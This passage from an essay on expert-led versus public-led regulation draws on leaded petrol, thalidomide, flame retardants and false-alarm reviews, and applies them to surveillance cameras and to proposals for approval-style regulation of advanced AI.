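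Evidence is mixed on whether people get used to being watched. Security cameras once alarmed people and now hardly attract notice. But concern about government rose in Pew's surveys between 2019 and 2023, when growing used to surveillance should have reduced it. Younger adults, who have lived with digital surveillance all their lives, are also less accepting of some police tools than older adults. Pew found that 57% of people under 30 thought it acceptable for police to obtain footage from home cameras in a criminal investigation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 or over. Age differences may have other causes, such as differing trust in the police.

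Supporters of the argument had expected licence-plate readers to become as ordinary as security cameras, and for several years the readers did spread with little resistance. The reversal of 2026 shows that people can stop tolerating a small loss of privacy when they learn how it combines with others, although thousands of police agencies still use the readers.

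## What the precedents imply for surveillance and other technologies

Campaigners for restrictions on surveillance often argue that governments took lead out of petrol and kept thalidomide off the American market before most people understood the danger, so they can act as early on cameras and databases. Third Bit makes a similar argument about technology companies in general, and says anyone who trusts the market with hidden hazards should explain why this time is different. Such arguments tend to simplify the record. The Third Bit chapter says Frances Kelsey's scepticism spared the United States, but doctors had given thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans.

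Set out in steps, the argument is as follows.

1. People exposed to latent harm usually cannot detect it or trace its cause.
2. Scientists and officials can, and they usually do so before the public.
3. Exposure continues while the public learns, and much of the harm is permanent.
4. Governments have reduced such harm by acting before most people understood it.
5. Surveillance causes harm of the same kind.

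Conclusion: governments may restrict surveillance on expert advice before most people understand its risks.

The conclusion also depends on the moral assumption that preventing serious harm can justify a restriction citizens have not knowingly agreed to. No precedent can prove that assumption, and someone who thinks consent matters more than safety could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

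### Five episodes compared

| Episode | Who knew | Who acted | The public's part | How long action took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Some scientists suspected that exhaust was harmful. New York newspaper readers knew the outline | Cities and states banned sales. A federal committee then cleared the fuel | Alarm over workers' deaths led to the bans, then faded | Bans followed the deaths quickly. Sales resumed about a year after Ethyl suspended them |
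| Lead removed in America | Clair Patterson, then EPA staff | The EPA, with the courts' support | Concern about pollution helped to pass a general law | 8 years from Patterson's paper to the health rule, 30 to the end of sales |
| Lead removed in Britain | The Chief Medical Officer, later campaigners | Ministers | A campaign hurried ministers into a decision | 12 years from the first official advice to the decision, 29 to the end of sales |
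| Thalidomide in America | FDA reviewers saw gaps in the evidence. Doctors abroad found the link | The FDA withheld approval | None at first. Alarm in 1962 helped to change the law | No delay in withholding approval, but almost 8 months to recall the samples |
| Flame retardants in America | Chemists and some officials | States and the EPA ended the use of pentaBDE. California changed its standard | Little over pentaBDE. A newspaper series came just before the order to revise the standard | About 6 years from the Swedish milk study for pentaBDE, 15 for the standard |

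Officials acted before the public understood the risk when they withheld thalidomide, limited lead in American petrol and ended the use of pentaBDE. Public pressure drove or hastened the bans of 1924, the British decision on lead, the 1962 drug law and probably the new furniture standard. Experts therefore do not always have to wait for the public, but these cases give little support to the idea that they manage best alone.

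The FDA had the easiest task because Merrell could not sell thalidomide without the FDA's approval, and no American industry yet depended on the drug. By 1973 the EPA was restricting an additive that refiners had used for 50 years, and in 2012 California had to undo its own rule. Five episodes are too few to separate the effects of law, industry and opinion, but officials' powers seem to explain more of the timing of regulation than public knowledge does.

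The durations also depend on the starting point. If the American count begins with William Mansfield Clark's warning of October 1922 instead of Patterson's paper, the health rule took 51 years. Advocates on either side can make a government look quick or negligent by choosing which warning should have been enough to prompt action.

### Who notices the harm

The claim that people cannot detect latent harm is largely true of the chemicals, except among people who worked close to the hazard, such as the midwife Pat Sparrow.

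Camera networks are hard to notice mainly because their operators do not publish what the networks do, whereas thalidomide's injury to an embryo was hidden by biology, and no document in 1958 would have revealed it to the mother. Once Sam Aly obtained the search logs in Pflugerville, one resident with no special training could see the problem. The case for leaving surveillance to experts is therefore weaker, since governments could remove much of the public's ignorance by opening the records.

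Experts do usually detect latent harm first, but they can also be wrong as a group. The 1926 committee allowed leaded petrol back on sale, and fire specialists wrote the rule that put flame retardants into Californian sofas. Other experts corrected both mistakes, as defenders of the expert-first view point out, but Patterson's correction came 39 years after the committee's report, and California's furniture rule also lasted 39 years. Anyone who counts the harm done while the public was learning should also count the harm done before experts corrected these mistakes.

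Corruption explains only part of these failures. Emery Hayhurst was secretly working for Ethyl, but the seven committee members apparently were not. They went wrong partly because Ethyl supplied their evidence about street air and nobody funded the further research they asked for. The Californian officials wrote a fire test without considering the chemicals that makers would use to pass it. To avoid such mistakes, a government would need to pay for independent data and consult specialists in a rule's side effects as well as in the danger it addresses. The FDA's review of thalidomide came close to this, because three specialists examined the same application and none had produced the evidence.

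### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

Suppose a hazard would do $10 million of harm a year if it is real, and a ban would cost $1 million a year in lost benefits whether or not it is. On average, the ban is cheaper if the hazard has more than a 10% chance of being real. If the ban would cost $8 million a year, officials need to be more than 80% sure that the hazard is real. This is why companies argue about cost as hard as about health, as the oil companies did over the lead rule.

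The threshold should be higher if research will soon settle the question, because waiting then does little harm, and lower if the harm is permanent. Lead and thalidomide both did permanent harm, whereas a government can lift a ban. But restrictions also last when nobody reviews them. In 1865 Britain's Parliament limited heavy steam engines on the roads to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The law also covered the much lighter motor cars developed later, and Parliament did not raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Some historians think this lost Britain its early lead in car-making. A needless restriction can therefore cause latent harm too, because buyers don't miss cars that were never built.

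Famous precedents cannot show how often early action is a mistake. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the European Environment Agency's review of alleged false alarms. The editors of the agency's first collection had asked industry representatives for examples and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched books and articles, many by critics of regulation, and interviewed people in industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction.

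They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken action and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and then on journal articles. The table gives the number of cases in each category.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
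| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did not return in force, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. The vaccinations did the most damage. After a new strain of flu infected soldiers at a New Jersey army base, President Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. A member of an earlier committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread, but the minutes record no real discussion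 of this. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare paralysing illness, six of them fatal. The illness was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others.

Only 32 of the 88 cases had a clear verdict of real or false, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, the proportion would rise to 20 out of 64, or almost a third. The verdicts are also open to dispute. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published the count earlier, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria labelled highly uncertain risks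 as real. In Cox's view, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, which could explain why they found so few false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and at least one entry looks wrong. They list Tris as an alarm that no regulator acted on, although the CPSC banned children's clothing containing it in 1977. Correcting that entry would not add a false alarm, since Tris caused cancer in animals. The review is good evidence that critics of precaution have often chosen poor examples, but weak evidence about how often regulators are wrong, because it could not include needless restrictions that nobody complained about in print.

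### How surveillance differs from a poison

A laboratory can measure lead in blood, and nobody disputes that lower intelligence is bad for a child. But two neighbours can agree on every fact about a number-plate camera, including who searches the pictures and how often it misreads a plate, and still disagree about whether it does harm. One objects to the police having a record of everybody's journeys, while the other accepts it because it helps find stolen cars. An expert on databases has no special authority to settle that disagreement.

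However, an inspector can count some of the harm, such as wrongful stops, as one did in Los Angeles, and searches with no lawful purpose. Officials could set limits on errors and misuse without deciding what privacy is worth. The history of lead also involved value judgements, such as Hayhurst's view that progress required some risk. Jacqueline McGlade, who directed the European Environment Agency, thought the mistake in the climate debate was asking the public to settle a scientific question that few people were trained to answer. She would have asked which matters people and governments should decide and which they should leave to experts. For surveillance, experts could establish what a system collects and how well it works, and elected councils could decide whether to have it.

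Another difference is that the state often does the surveillance itself. The FDA gained nothing from the sale of thalidomide, but police forces and intelligence agencies want the data they collect, and they know more about their systems than any outside reviewer. An expert-first policy could therefore mean relying on the NSA to judge whether its own surveillance goes too far. Defenders reply that independent judges and boards can restrain an agency, but American ones did so only after Edward Snowden's leak had given them the facts and a reason to act.

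Secrecy is an even greater problem for the comprehension-first view. If government may restrict only what the public understands, an agency can best protect a surveillance programme by keeping it secret. Supporters of the view also usually ask for public understanding before government bans a technology, but not before government deploys it. San Diego, for example, put cameras in its streetlights before most residents understood them. If consent is the reason to require understanding, a city should also explain cameras to residents before installing them.

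Rules that lack public support may also fail to last. In 1977, the FDA proposed banning saccharin after rats fed on it developed bladder cancer. It was the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, so dieters protested, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the rats' cancers came from a process that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000. The objectors were right about the product, although probably few of them knew anything about the biology involved.

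Public support matters more to a lasting restriction on surveillance than it did to the removal of lead, because limits on surveillance are easier to undo. The American limit on lead was unpopular, yet it survived the Reagan administration, largely because Joel Schwartz had evidence that it worked. Once refiners and carmakers had rebuilt their businesses around unleaded petrol, they had no reason to go back. But a police force can switch its cameras on again in an afternoon, and after a frightening crime many voters will want it to.

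### Positions between the two views

Most governments have options between waiting for everyone to understand a risk and consulting nobody, and one is to rely on a small informed public. The supporters of CLEAR and the residents who studied San Diego's streetlights were tiny minorities, but they understood enough to question officials and explain the issues to others. Anthony Downs's work suggests that a large democracy can't expect more than this. But small groups represent only themselves, and Citizens for Fire Safety showed how easily an industry can imitate one. Councils can reduce that danger by asking every group that testifies who funds it.

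Compulsory disclosure gives such groups information they can use, but it has a poor record as a substitute for regulation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call transparency necessary but insufficient, and use cigarettes as an example. American packets carried a mild one-line warning from 1966, while the companies withheld their own research and lobbied against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Ethyl's 1926 label disclosed the lead but changed very little. California's furniture label was more useful, because buyers who read it could choose an untreated sofa. Drivers can't avoid plate readers if the whole town has them, so disclosure about surveillance has to reach people who can influence the policy, such as reporters and councillors.

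Citizens' juries try to teach a small group of people about an issue. The organisers choose people who reflect the wider population, pay them for their time, let them question experts and ask them for a recommendation. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 members of the public to consider technologies such as face recognition. The participants asked for stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for the technology's use. They had started with little knowledge but could evidently discuss the subject in detail.

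A citizens' jury is well suited to questions of value, such as how much privacy to give up for faster detective work, but it depends on experts for its facts. A jury in 1925 that heard only from Ethyl and the Bureau of Mines would probably have reached the same verdict as the Surgeon General's committee. A jury also leaves the rest of Britain's 53 million or so adults no better informed, and ministers can ignore its advice.

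When the facts are uncertain, a government can restrict or permit a technology until a fixed date and pay for research in the meantime. Hansen and Tickner recommend building reviews into decisions so that officials can change course when they learn more. In three of the four false alarms, all except food irradiation, officials could not have known at the outset that the danger was not real. Reaching the date must have a consequence. The 1926 committee wanted further study of leaded petrol, but Congress could ignore the request because the permission to sell had no end date. By contrast, the law behind the NSA's phone records programme had an expiry date, which forced Congress to make a decision. The choice between a temporary limit and a temporary permission matters as much as the date, because a limit that lapses automatically favours the technology and a permission that lapses automatically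 favours its critics.

That choice is about the burden of proof, which Yandell Henderson wanted to move to the makers of leaded petrol in 1925. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes some of the resistance to acting early to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that a product causes harm. If whoever introduces a technology bears the burden, doubt delays the product instead of prolonging the exposure. This suits surveillance in one respect, because it is fair to ask a police force that wants cameras to show what they record, who will search the records and whether the cameras reduce crime. Cynthia Lum's experiment shows that outsiders can test the effect on crime.

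But no police force could prove that its cameras are harmless, since people disagree about what counts as harm, so a city that demanded such proof would in effect ban them. The requirement also delays useful tools, and small suppliers may be unable to afford the tests. It works best when the law lists what the applicant has to show and leaves the final judgement to people whom voters can remove. The American city ordinances come close to this, although the experience of Berkeley's police board shows that a review achieves little when the reviewers receive the contract at the last minute.

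### Artificial intelligence

Several writers have proposed that advanced AI models should need approval as drugs do. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has long studied the FDA, doubts that the model transfers easily. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) explains that drug approval requires a firm to run experiments and lets the regulator veto the product based on the results. This needs a definite product, a known firm and a list of possible harms whose likelihood somebody can estimate. A drug is one molecule, and reviewers know to look for harms such as liver damage, whereas an AI model can change after release, other firms can build on it, and nobody has a complete list of what might go wrong. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more hopeful, because so few companies can afford to train the largest models. Its proposal borrows mainly from aircraft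 certification and would require permission before training as well as before sale. It identifies a danger that a company will use a model internally without approval, much as Merrell gave out thalidomide before the FDA had decided. Carpenter suggests trying parts of an approval system first, since governments may find rules on AI easier to reverse than rules elsewhere.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for the state's report on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill to regulate the most powerful models. In it, Bommasani and colleagues looked for lessons in the early internet, the tobacco industry and oil companies' research on climate change, with shorter notes on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. They concluded that governments should act while a technology is still taking shape, make companies disclose what they know and have outsiders check it. They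 did not assume that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives, and they pointed out that a person can wear a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. Their cases have the same weakness as the precedents for regulating surveillance, because the dangers in all three main studies proved real. The swine flu vaccinations would have been a useful test of the advice to act early.

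The public does not need experts to raise the alarm about AI. In 2024 surveys, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of AI experts (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). Both groups worried that government would regulate too little (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The experts may since have become more worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models, though that survey put different questions to a different sample. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys of the public and found that negative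 views outnumbered positive ones in each. In Pew's latest, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. These answers measure concern, which people can feel without knowing how AI might harm them. But *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and that the regulators people trusted most were independent experts from outside both government and the industry. Many Americans seem willing to let experts act on AI before the public understands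 the risks, as long as those experts are independent.
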